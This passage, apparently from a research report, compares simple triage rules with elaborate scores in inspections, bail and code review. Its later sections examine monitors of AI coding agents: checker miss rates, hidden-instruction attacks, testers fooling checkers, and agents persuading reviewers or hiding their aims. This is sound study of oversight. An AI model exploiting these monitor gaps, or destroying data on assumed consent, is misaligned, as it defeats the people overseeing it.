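OSHA still uses simple criteria, none of which is a multi-year average. According to Claims Journal (2025), it now selects workplaces that had a high injury rate in 2023, had a rising rate over three years, reported a rate suspiciously far below the industry average, or filed no report.

### Restaurants, and inspectors who ignored the advice

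Restaurant inspectors in a large American city had to visit every restaurant in their area twice a year, but reached only 40% of them. In early 2016 the city tried three ways of choosing where to go. In the first, inspectors ranked restaurants themselves, as they normally would. The second was a simple method that ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The third was more elaborate, a random forest that used past violations, Yelp reviews, and details such as opening hours and price range. It had been among the winners of a contest with more than 700 sign-ups.

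Each inspector got a list that mixed the top picks from all three methods in random order, and wasn't told which method had made each pick. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) compared what the inspectors found, counting one point for a minor fault, two for a critical one, and five for a risk of food-borne illness.

| Only this method had the restaurant in its top 20 | Average violation points | Restaurants inspected | Share of its picks that inspectors visited |
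|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' own ranking | 6.8 | 171 | 58% |
| Average of past violations | 11.7 | 28 | 29% |
| Random forest | 11.8 | 29 | 27% |

Both data-based methods beat the inspectors by a wide margin, and the random forest beat the simple average by 0.15 points. But those two methods' groups each had fewer than 30 restaurants, so the true difference between them could be about four points in either direction. The experiment is good evidence that past violations are useful, but only weak evidence that other data adds nothing.

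The city gained little from either method, because inspectors were about half as likely to visit a recommended restaurant as one they had chosen themselves. The 228 visits in the table averaged about 8 points. If inspectors had made all of those visits to restaurants picked by the simple ranking, the average would have been closer to 11.7, assuming the restaurants they skipped were as bad as the ones they visited.

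Inspectors said the recommendations ignored travel distance, but an unvisited recommended restaurant was often closer than the one they went to next. Glaeser and colleagues also found little evidence that inspectors prioritised overdue visits or more serious violations. The inspectors seem to have relied on their own rules of thumb, such as favouring older businesses. The restaurants they picked had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 for the simple ranking's picks and 1.7 for the random forest's.

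The researchers also interviewed 29 inspection departments elsewhere. Every department that had tried a sophisticated model had gone back to something simpler. Many of the others had never used data because they thought they had too little, although all of them had records of past inspections. For the published version, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) extended the interviews to 55 departments. They again concluded that inspectors' overrides did not improve outcomes.

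A firm that reviews agents' work can avoid part of this problem by automatically filling the review queue with the outputs its triage rule selects. If reviewers can instead pick from a longer list of suggestions, whether they follow the triage method may matter more than whether it is a simple rule or an elaborate score.

### Searches for weapons

New York police made about 760,000 stops between 2008 and 2012 on suspicion that someone was carrying an illegal weapon. Officers found one in about 3.6% of the stops, usually a knife. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) asked how many of these weapons the police could have found with far fewer stops. They built their models on stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested them on 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012.

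The full model was a logistic regression with 7,705 variables, including combinations of the person's age and build, the time, the place and the officer's reasons for the stop. The simple rule uses only three of those reasons. An officer gives three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge, and one for sights or sounds of criminal activity, then checks whether the total reaches a threshold set for the area.

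The police could have found half the weapons by making 6% of the stops with the full model or 8% with the simple rule. That is about 17,300 stops compared with 23,100, or a third more for the simple rule. The gap looks smaller when both are given the same number of stops. The full model found 58% of the weapons in its top 10% of stops, so it would have found roughly 54% in its top 8%, compared with 50% for the simple rule.

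To set the simple rule's area thresholds, though, the researchers had to estimate separate values for 77 precincts and three types of location from some 300,000 past stops. When they tried one threshold for the whole city, the rule did considerably worse. The same sign was evidently more informative in some places than in others. For example, "suspicious object" predicted a weapon less well where police stopped many people on weak grounds. A firm using AI agents might likewise find that sending data outside the company is alarming for one team and routine for another, and that its decision tree needs different thresholds for each.

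Police officers chose their stops much better when they made fewer of them. After court rulings against the practice, they made 3,985 weapon stops in the last four months of 2013, down from 33,683 in the same months of 2012, and the share that turned up a weapon rose from 3% to 11%. Goel and colleagues estimate that the full model, choosing the same number of stops, would have found weapons in 17% of them. By that estimate, officers found about a third fewer weapons than the model would have.

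These results have two serious weaknesses. The data cover only people whom officers decided to stop, so police can't use either method to decide whom to stop in the first place. Officers also recorded their reasons after the stop. An officer who had just found a knife may have been more inclined to tick "suspicious object", which would make the strongest cue in the simple rule look more predictive than it is.

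Two methods that find similar numbers of weapons can also differ in whom they burden. Black people accounted for 61% of the stops in the test data, but 49% of the top-ranked tenth under the simple rule and 44% under the full model.

### Bail

Like inspectors, judges who set bail must decide which few cases get the more burdensome treatment. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) studied 165,000 cases in which a judge either released a defendant before trial or set bail. The legal question was whether the defendant would return to court.

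Their simple rule uses only age and the number of court dates the defendant has missed before:

| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

The judge adds the two numbers and releases anyone who scores 10 or less. A 22-year-old who has missed one court date scores 12 and must post bail. A 55-year-old who has missed four court dates scores 10 and is released.

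To build such a rule, the researchers picked a few good predictors, fit an ordinary logistic regression to them, then rescaled the weights so that the largest was 10 and rounded them to whole numbers. They compared the result with a random forest that used 64 facts about each case. At any given release rate, nearly the same share of defendants failed to appear in court under the two methods.

Both did better than the judges. With the cut-off above, judges would set bail for 16% of defendants instead of 31%, and the share who miss a court date would rise only from 13.3% to an estimated 13.6%. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others released only half, so part of the gain comes from treating similar people alike.

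Nobody knows whether defendants for whom the judge set bail would have come back if released, so the researchers' estimate relies on outcomes filled in by another statistical model. If judges noticed warning signs that are missing from the records, the rule would look safer than it is. The researchers checked for this and report that their conclusions hold. A firm that learns from its own reviews has a similar gap in its data, because it never finds out which unreviewed outputs were risky.

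Jung and colleagues also tested their method on 22 public datasets and found it competitive with leading machine-learning methods in many cases. Their rule is a weighted sum, not a fast-and-frugal tree, so the bail result supports short checklists in general more than trees.

### Defects in code

Software teams deciding which code to inspect for defects face the closest equivalent of the firm's problem. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, tested fast-and-frugal trees on ten open-source Java projects. They used older releases to build trees with four questions about the properties of a class (a unit of code), such as how many other classes it depends on. They then used the trees to predict which classes in the newest release had defects.

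One of their two measures, P_opt, takes inspection effort into account. Developers are imagined reading the code in the order a model recommends, and a curve tracks the share of defects they have found against the share of lines they have read. If S is the area under such a curve, then

P_opt = 1 − (S for the best possible order − S for the model) / (S for the best possible order − S for the worst possible order)

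P_opt is 1 for a perfect inspection order and 0 for the worst. Chen and colleagues describe it as a test of what people find in the first 20% of the code, but the formula seems to count what they find across all of the code. A model could therefore score well and still do poorly at a small budget.

The trees beat four rival methods, including logistic regression and naive Bayes, on nearly every project by both measures, but they had considerable advantages. As in the test on ten datasets, the software chose each tree using the same measure that was then used to compare the methods, while the rivals had no such tuning. The researchers also picked one rival at random from each of four groups that an earlier study had ranked by performance, so two of the four came from the weaker half. Defects were also common, with more than half of the classes affected in five of the ten test releases.

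Of the 40 winning trees, 39 flagged some code as defective at the first question. The most common pattern was to flag the most suspicious classes first, then clear three groups of safer ones and flag the rest. Chen and colleagues conclude that their data fall into a few distinct clumps, which short trees can separate but smoother methods blur together.

Trees can also work on text that has first been turned into cues. In *Can You Explain That, Better?*, Agrawal, Tu and Menzies (2018) used software to sort the words of NASA bug reports into ten topics, then built trees that used four of them. The trees identified severe bugs about as well as support vector machines that used thousands of word counts. The study tested classification without a fixed inspection budget, but it is relevant here because agents' outputs are also mostly text.

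### Lines read or items opened?

An older dispute among software researchers shows that the answer can depend on whether the budget is measured in lines read or changes opened. In 2016 Yang and colleagues reported that very simple rankings, such as smallest first, often found more defective code changes than trained models when developers read 20% of the changed lines. Fu and Menzies repeated the work and found that the results varied between projects, so a team would still need past data to pick a good ranking. Huang, Xia and Lo objected that the simple rankings make developers open many more changes, most of them false alarms.

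An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a project has 10 large changes of 500 lines each, 5 of them defective, and 100 small changes of 50 lines each, 10 of them defective. A large change is five times as likely to have a defect as a small one. The table gives the average results for two budgets.

| Budget | Order | Changes opened | Defective changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
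| 2,000 lines | Smallest first | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| 2,000 lines | Largest first | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 changes | Smallest first | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 changes | Largest first | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Reviewing the smallest changes first works best when the budget is a number of lines, but does much worse than the alternatives when the budget is a number of changes. The invented firm's budget is 200 outputs of any length, so a rule that did well with a line budget could do badly there. If long outputs take reviewers much more time than short ones, the firm should probably set its budget in hours instead.

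### Vulnerabilities, where the elaborate score may win

Companies learn of far more vulnerabilities in their software than they can quickly fix. A common rule of thumb is to patch every vulnerability with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which the security association FIRST publishes, instead estimates the probability that attackers will try to use each known vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST released the system's fourth version in March 2025.

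The elaborate score has strong advantages here because it can draw on a large and growing record of real attacks, many weak signs of attackers' interest, and frequent updates. The severity rule is also easy to beat, because it measures how much damage an attack could do, which is a poor guide to whether anyone will attempt one. A list of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using would be just as simple to apply and harder to beat. A win over the severity rule would therefore show that the rule uses the wrong cue, not that it uses too few.

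### What separates the cases

The table shows each simple rule's result as a share of the elaborate score's result with the same number of inspections. The figure for police stops uses the 54% estimate above.

| Setting | Cases to learn from | How common the target was | Simple rule's share of the elaborate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace inspections | about 16,000 | Researchers counted injuries | 86–90% |
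| Restaurant inspections | more than 30,000 | Researchers counted violations | 99%, but very uncertain |
| Police stops | about 300,000 | 3.6% of stops | about 92% |
| Bail | about 38,000 | 15% of released defendants | nearly 100% |
| Code defects | 244 to 2,411 per project | 2–99% of classes | Trees did better, but rivals were untuned |

The complex models had tens or hundreds of thousands of past cases in most of these settings and still gained little over simple rules. A shortage of examples, which favoured trees in the medical comparisons, therefore cannot explain why simple rules kept up here. The invented firm has only a handful of confirmed risky outputs, so it should expect even less from a model trained on them, though an AI model that reads the output would also draw on what it learned from other data.

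The strength of the best cues explains more. Age and missed court dates carried nearly all the useful information for bail decisions. When Goel and colleagues simplified their police model, 13 of the officers' 18 standard reasons for a stop, including "furtive movements", got a weight of zero. For workplaces and restaurants, the best cue was each place's own past record. A single command from an agent has no past record, which may put simple rules at a disadvantage. The firm could instead keep records for each kind of task or each part of its code, but these studies don't show how well that would work.

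Simple rules and elaborate scores both work better when risks are stable. Dangerous workplaces tend to stay dangerous, which is why a four-year average works and models built on data from 2001 to 2006 still did well on lists from 2007 to 2010. Attackers' interests shift faster, and a fixed rule can't follow them the way a regularly retrained score can. Agents change with every new model, so their behaviour may shift more like attackers' interests than like workplace hazards. But retraining needs a steady supply of new confirmed cases, and a firm that finds at most a few dozen risky outputs a week would not have many.

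The evidence is thinnest for rare targets. Most of the targets in these studies were far more common than the firm's 0.5%. The exception is guns, which police found in only about 0.4% of weapon stops. Goel and colleagues built a separate full model for guns, trained on roughly 1,300 examples. It needed 12% of stops to find half the guns, twice the share needed to find half of all weapons.

At the invented firm, reviewing 12% of outputs would mean 1,200 reviews a week, six times the budget. The firm's invented tree finds half the risky outputs with 200 reviews, so its cues are much better than the police's. Real cues for agents' outputs might be that good, because a program can check exactly what a command deletes, while an officer has to guess what is in a pocket. Goel and colleagues did not test the three-cue rule on guns, so we don't know whether a simple rule would have done as well as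 the full model on a target that rare.

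## How do cheap rules perform on the outputs of AI agents?

Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, use simple rules to decide which actions can run without any check, not which ones a person reviews. An AI model checks the rest. A person sees only the few actions that the model blocks and the agent can't replace with something safer, which in one OpenAI example was three actions in 10,000.

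Tests so far suggest that cheap rules are suited to choosing which agent outputs people should review. They are good at finding work that nobody needs to read, but they miss many dangerous actions when used alone to find them. In the test closest to this question, rules cut the amount an AI auditor read by more than two thirds, but the share of unsafe runs it caught fell from 81.5% to 72.8%.

### Claude Code's auto mode as a tree

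Auto mode decides on each action before it runs. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The design that Anthropic described in March has the form of a fast-and-frugal tree with four questions:

| Question | Answer that ends the process | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a read-only tool, or something the user always allows? | Yes | Run |
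| Is it an edit to a file inside the project folder? | Yes | Run |
| Does a fast AI check see a reason to block it? | No | Run |
| Does a slower AI check agree? | No | Run |
| | Yes | Block |

The first two questions are rules that take little compute. File searches pass at once because they can't change anything. Edits inside the project pass because developers normally keep earlier versions and can undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to an AI model, which is instructed to block when in doubt and first gives a one-word answer. If that answer is "block", the model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.

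Every exit before the last question passes the action, which is the pattern that flags the fewest actions. That makes sense when dangerous actions are rare, but each question is another chance to let a risky one through. Edits inside the project never reach the AI check, however harmful they are.

Users can also weaken the tree by writing rules that allow too much. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule that always allowed some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on. The users' rules triaged commands by the name of the program, which reveals very little about what the program will do.

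### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the two AI checks on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Safe actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then slow check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

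The slow check can only overturn a block, so it can never add a false alarm or catch something the fast check missed. Here it removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses.

That trade can be a good one when reviews are scarce. Suppose the invented firm sent every blocked action to a person and had these same error rates. The fast check alone would flag about 890 actions a week, 47 of them risky. If people reviewed a random 200 of those, they would see about 10 risky actions. With the slow check added, the firm would flag about 81 actions, 41 or 42 of them risky, and people could review them all. They would see about four times as many risky actions in less than half the time, even though the two checks together would miss more risky actions than the fast check alone.

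The 17% is the weakest figure in this calculation because it is based on only nine cases out of 52. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it is presumably an average over several runs. The slow check certainly adds misses, but 52 cases are too few to estimate how many accurately.

The cases may also be easier than average, because Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

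In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change has not asked it to overwrite the shared history. One of the three questions in the invented firm's tree is whether the user named the target. Auto mode's errors suggest that this may be the hardest of the three to answer, even for an AI model, although it sounds like a simple yes-or-no question.

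Later tests gave very different miss rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, added artificial attacks to real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the check, and reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. In the tester study, where every command was plainly dangerous, the check missed 11%.

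At the other extreme, BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. This is a second-hand account, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a large gap between clear and ambiguous cases would fit Anthropic's finding that the hard part is judging consent.

### When auto mode calls a person

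When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. Auto mode prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, the session ends instead.

This rule triages whole sessions using only a count of blocks. False alarms alone should rarely trigger it. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 safe actions to collect 20 blocks. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if they were independent, but an agent that keeps retrying the same harmless step could easily collect three.

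Counting blocks finds agents that repeatedly attempt blocked actions, but it may leave a session with one very dangerous attempt unreviewed. The firm could review every session with at least one block, but that might be too many. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block. At that rate, the invented firm would have to review 1,000 of its 10,000 sessions, five times its review budget.

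OpenAI uses a similar rule for Codex. According to its *Auto-review* documentation, the current version interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 checks in the same turn. A limit based on recent checks is less likely than a limit on total refusals in a session to interrupt an agent just because it has worked for a long time.

### Why the checker doesn't read the agent's explanations

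Auto mode's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's comments or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removes the comments so that the agent cannot persuade the checker that, for example, the user has implicitly approved a deletion. Agents can persuade human reviewers too, as happened with the data analysts who repeated their coding agent's arguments. Removing the files and web pages protects the checker from any instructions an attacker has put in them.

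Anthropic also tested the checker with other combinations of inputs on its set of real dangerous actions. The checker missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was given the actions alone, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Information from the user was the only addition that helped, and the checker did worse when it was also given the agent's comments and what the agent had read.

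With this choice, if an agent cancels a job that the user never mentioned by number, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. The same evidence suggests showing human reviewers the user's request and the proposed action first, and the agent's justification later or not at all. Anthropic tested this only on its AI checker, so whether it would help people is a guess.

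### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex starts with a single cheap question: does the action stay inside the sandbox? The sandbox is a restricted area where the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. If an action needs to leave it, a second agent decides whether to allow this. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

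| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no check | 9,280 |
| Second agent approved the action | 713 |
| Second agent refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Second agent refused, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, users would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. The sandbox check removed 93% of the actions before any model had to read them. Unlike most cues, it also limits the damage from its mistakes, because an action inside the sandbox cannot send data over the network.

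These figures show how few actions reach a person, but not how much harm gets through, because nobody counted the risky actions among the 10,000. If 50 of them (0.5%) were risky, as at the invented firm, the seven refusals could have covered at most 14% of those. The real number was probably much lower, since 0.5% may be a high base rate for single actions.

Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases to measure misses. The second agent refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 99.3% of attacks by hidden instructions that tried to run code or send data out. The refusal rate for attacks fell to 90.2% when other kinds, such as destructive deletions, were included. The researchers say most of the additional misses were not serious.

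OpenAI acknowledges that testers found ways to mislead the second agent, and it does not expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees. Auto-review also does not protect against an agent that deliberately hides its aims, because such an agent could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not monitor.

In an outside evaluation by Trajectory Labs, attacks through hidden instructions succeeded 19.03% of the time against one OpenAI model with no restrictions, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review on. Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, commissioned and published the evaluation, and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version.

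### Cheap rules in front of an AI auditor

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested whether simple rules can choose which actions to examine. They replayed recorded runs of four older models on office tasks, in which simulated colleagues sometimes pressed the agent to do something unsafe. They kept only the runs where a checking program and an AI judge agreed on whether the run was safe, which left 303 fairly clear cases.

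Some of the rules matched a single action by features such as its type or certain words in a command. Others matched a sequence of actions, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending something out. When a rule matched, an AI auditor read the action together with the agent's recent history and classified it as benign, suspicious or malicious. The whole run counted as detected if it received one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones.

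The researchers began with one broad rule, which selected every action that could change something or send information out, and with generic instructions for the auditor. Another AI model then revised both over five rounds. It kept a revision only if this score went up:

score = share of unsafe runs caught − share of safe runs flagged − 0.1 × (tokens used ÷ tokens used at the start)

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, which determine most of its cost. The table shows results for 149 runs on tasks that were not used for tuning. The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

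| What the auditor read | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% (66 of 81) | 11.8% (8 of 68) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by untuned rules | 37.0% (30 of 81) | 13.2% (9 of 68) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by tuned rules | 72.8% (59 of 81) | 5.9% (4 of 68) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned rules cut token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but seven fewer unsafe runs were caught. In two further simulations, each with ten attacks and ten harmless runs, the rules cut token use by 82% and 86%. The auditor caught every attack with or without the rules and raised no false alarms, but the attacks were probably too easy to reveal a difference in detection.

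The improvement from 37.0% to 72.8% probably came more from tuning the auditor's instructions than from tuning the rules. Even with the untuned rules, the auditor received about four fifths as many actions as in a full audit, so skipped actions can hardly explain why it caught fewer than half as many unsafe runs. Zhang and colleagues tuned the rules and the instructions together, so their results can't separate the two effects.

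The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned version missed, and the tuned version evidently caught three that the full audit missed. In five of the ten, no rule selected the decisive action. One was a software upgrade and another a Python command, and neither contained any word on the rules' list. The third was a final report, a kind of output that no rule covered. The other two were clicks in a web browser, and the log recorded only the button's number, so no rule could have recognised them as dangerous. A log that included the button's label might have made it easy.

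In the other five runs, the rules selected the relevant actions, but the auditor judged them too mildly or did not reach three suspicious verdicts. An auditor that reads more actions has more chances to reach three. If only malicious verdicts had counted, the tuned version would have caught 63.0% of the unsafe runs and the full audit 61.7%. The full audit's advantage therefore depends on how the researchers combined suspicious verdicts.

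Some of the detections came from the auditing model provider's safety filter rather than the auditor's judgement. The filter sometimes refused to process a record because of its harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Refusals were the only basis for 14 of the tuned version's 59 detections. If refusals had not counted, the tuned version would have caught at least 55.6% and the full audit at least 64.2%. These are minimums because the auditor stopped after a refusal and might otherwise have found something later in the run.

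Treating a refusal as an alarm is reasonable in practice, since refusals came overwhelmingly from unsafe runs. But the firm's reviewers would also get some strange cases, such as a refusal that went away when the researchers removed the word "silently" from a task about taking screenshots.

### What the false alarms would do to a review queue

The false alarm rate was much less stable than the detection rate. On a separate validation set of 74 runs, the tuned version caught 78.0% of the unsafe runs but also flagged 24.2% of the safe ones, four times the share in the final test. Several harmless runs in that set repeatedly received suspicious verdicts. Counting three suspicious verdicts as a detection added eight correct detections and one false alarm in the final test, but two correct detections and five false alarms in validation.

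More than half of the runs in the final test were unsafe, so even a high false alarm rate produced only a handful of false alarms, but ordinary work would produce far more. The next table applies the measured rates to the invented firm, treating each of its 10,000 weekly outputs as a whole session. The last column is based on people reviewing 200 flagged sessions chosen at random.

| Rates taken from | Risky sessions flagged | Safe sessions flagged | Risky sessions among the 200 reviewed |
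|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit, final test | 41 | 1,171 | 7 |
| Tuned rules, final test | 36 | 585 | 12 |
| Tuned rules, validation | 39 | 2,412 | 3 |

With a fixed number of human reviews, the tuned rules could beat the full audit even though they catch fewer unsafe runs, because they also flag fewer safe ones. But the tuned rules raised four false alarms among 68 safe runs and the full audit raised eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two rows for tuned rules is larger than the gap between the rules and the full audit, so the firm would have to measure false alarms on its own work before choosing.

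The score used for tuning also ignores the base rate. Apart from a small penalty for tokens, it works like balanced accuracy, so at the hypothetical firm, tuning on it could also add up to 199 false alarms to catch one more bad output.

In this experiment, the rules selected actions for an AI model to read, and there would be too many for people to read instead. At 2.33 selected actions per run, 10,000 sessions a week would give reviewers about 23,300 actions. The real number would probably be lower but still far above a budget of 200, because safe sessions may trigger fewer rules than the unsafe runs that made up half of the test.

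### Dangers that a rule can recognise

A rule may miss danger because the log lacks the necessary fact, as with the browser clicks. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes another reason, which better logs of the action would not fix. Some commands are clearly dangerous, such as one that deletes a whole disk, but the danger of others depends on their purpose. An agent may use exactly the same command to read a password whether it means to repair a faulty program or steal the password, so a rule that checks only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

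Yang tested 170 hand-written rules, and several AI models as judges, on two collections of agent actions. One contained 630 actions of the kinds the rules were written for. The other contained 189 realistic actions that Yang compiled separately, many dangerous only because of their purpose. Each system had to give each action the correct verdict, such as allow, warn or block.

| Test | Rules | AI judge |
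|---|---|---|
| 630 familiar kinds of action | 95.4% correct | 98.3% correct, combined with the rules |
| 189 unfamiliar actions | 48.1% correct | 83.6–85.2% correct |

Among familiar actions, the rules missed 6.1% of the dangerous ones, and adding an AI judge reduced this to 0.9% without causing more false alarms. Among unfamiliar actions, the rules wrongly flagged 22.4% of the safe ones.

Yang then wrote more rules for cloud computing and related tools. They raised the score on the unfamiliar actions from 48% to 56%, but made no difference in three categories where purpose matters most, including access to databases. The 189 actions covered eight categories, about two dozen each, so the finding of no difference is based on few cases. Yang also built the system and the test, but the argument about identical commands doesn't depend on the numbers.

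An AI judge can do better only if it has information beyond the command, such as the user's request. A cheap rule can also use that information if another system has already recorded it. For instance, a firm could require agents to list at the start which databases a task needs, then flag access to any others. Yang did not test such rules.

A rule could also look at what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy and gives an AI model a short report of the effects. In one example, the user had asked the agent to run a deployment program, which also overwrote a source file. Auto mode allowed the command, but the report showed the change at once. It would take little work to check such a report for changes to files that the task didn't mention.

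### Predicting how much work a review will take

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tested whether facts available when an agent submits a finished code change can predict how much effort its review will need. They studied 33,707 changes that agents had proposed to public software projects, and counted a change as high-effort if its number of reviews and comments was in the top fifth.

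The best predictors of effort were the number of lines added, the length of the description and the total size of the change. If maintainers reviewed only the 20% of changes with the highest predicted effort, they would see 69% of the high-effort ones. A language model that read the descriptions did barely better than chance, even though their length was a useful predictor.

In some tests, the size of a change was nearly enough on its own to tell costly changes from ordinary ones. The tests measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random costly change above a random ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

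| Test | Size alone | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Later changes | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Changes from projects not used in training | 0.65 | 0.83 |

A single cue performed almost as well as the full model when the test changes were simply newer, but much worse than the model on unfamiliar projects. A large change in one project may be routine in another, much as a "suspicious object" meant different things in different police precincts. The easier test, on newer changes, may also overstate how well both methods work. Maintainers merged 28.3% of the changes within a minute, which leaves almost no time for comments, so part of the task was recognising changes that nobody would discuss.

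*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection, including changes by people, and found effort much harder to predict. The models explained 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% of the variation in the time taken to merge a change. The most useful cues were again the number of lines and files changed. The results differ partly because it is easier to predict whether a change will be in the top fifth than to predict its exact number of comments. The time to merge also depends on things that can't be seen in the code, such as whether a reviewer is on holiday.

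Pansuriya and colleagues also tried a simple rule for predicting which changes maintainers would accept, based only on description length and number of files. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The best complex model reached only 0.68, so easily collected facts of any kind predicted acceptance poorly.

Predicted review effort doesn't measure risk. A long change that renames a variable everywhere may take an hour to read and do no harm, while deleting one line can remove a password check. Dao and colleagues noticed that the high-effort changes their model missed were often small and looked safe. A firm that selected outputs by predicted effort would fill its review queue with long ones, whether or not they were dangerous.

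Predicted effort is more useful as an estimate of review time. Suppose a reviewer at the invented firm has an hour. One change has a 10% chance of being risky and takes the whole hour to review, while six others each have a 5% chance and take ten minutes. Reviewing the six would find 0.3 risky changes on average, and reviewing the one would find 0.1. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that reviewers ranking answers from language models should consider, besides risk, how much harm an error would do, whether they could fix it, and how much effort the review would take. In the paper's test with a 20% budget, though, this fuller ranking and a ranking by risk alone nearly tied on one of the two main measures.

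### Reviewing the least confident outputs first

Another method, which needs no rules or past examples, is to review the outputs that the model itself seems least sure about. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this on answers to questions about company accounts. One small model got about 30% of 6,105 questions wrong, and people could review 20% of its answers.

| How reviewers choose the 20% | Share of all errors they see |
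|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| The model's own estimate that its answer is right | 37% |
| Several signs of confidence combined | 38% |
| A statistical model that reads the AI model's internal activity | 45% |
| Perfect choice | 66% |

The last row follows from there being more errors than reviews. Asking the model how sure it was nearly doubled the number of errors that reviewers would see, and combining several signs added almost nothing.

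The main limit of the method is that models are often confident when they are wrong. Wang took every question the model had got wrong, plus a sample of those it had got right, and had the model answer each one eight more times. For nearly two thirds of its errors, the model repeated the same wrong answer all eight times, and the usual signs of doubt were weakest for those errors. Reading the model's internal activity helped, but this requires thousands of answers already marked right or wrong and access that users of commercial models do not have. It also worked less well on a different set of financial questions. An agent that misunderstands its task may be just as confident when it deletes the wrong folder, though Wang tested only written answers.

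*PairAudit* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) looks for confident mistakes in another way. Its data are network traffic records rather than agents' outputs, and a trained model has labelled each record as an attack or harmless. PairAudit starts from a queue with the least confident labels first, then proposes replacing up to a third of it with cases whose labels look odd given the labels of the devices they connect to.

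PairAudit tests the swap before making it in full. It pairs each case it would add to the queue with one it would remove, and reviewers check both cases in some randomly chosen pairs. If the cases to be added turn out to contain more errors, PairAudit makes the rest of the swap. Otherwise it keeps the original queue. These test reviews count towards the budget, which was 10% of all cases. The table shows the average number of errors corrected with each method, including a rival method called Trust Score, which compares each case with known examples.

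| Data set | Least confident first | PairAudit | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW | 225 | 328 | 201 |
| CICIDS | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
| X-IIoTID | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| TON | 383 | 463 | 550 |

PairAudit beat the heuristic on all four data sets, by 21% to 77%. Trust Score beat PairAudit on two of them but did worse than the heuristic on the other two. On another data set, where the proposed swap was bad, PairAudit rejected it and lost only about 2% of the corrections to testing.

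The conditions were favourable because Tao and Jiang chose the four tasks after the fact, each task contained a type of attack absent from the model's training data, and they assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Still, the results show that when confident errors are common, an elaborate score can find many errors that least-confident-first misses.

Testing a new queue in pairs may be more useful to the invented firm than the score itself, because it works for any two triage rules. But if one in eight reviewed outputs is risky under either rule, as with the firm's tree, only about one pair in five will contain exactly one risky output. PairAudit requires at least three such pairs before adopting a swap. Collecting them would take about 28 reviews on average, and detecting a small difference between the rules would take many more.

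### When a model can read everything

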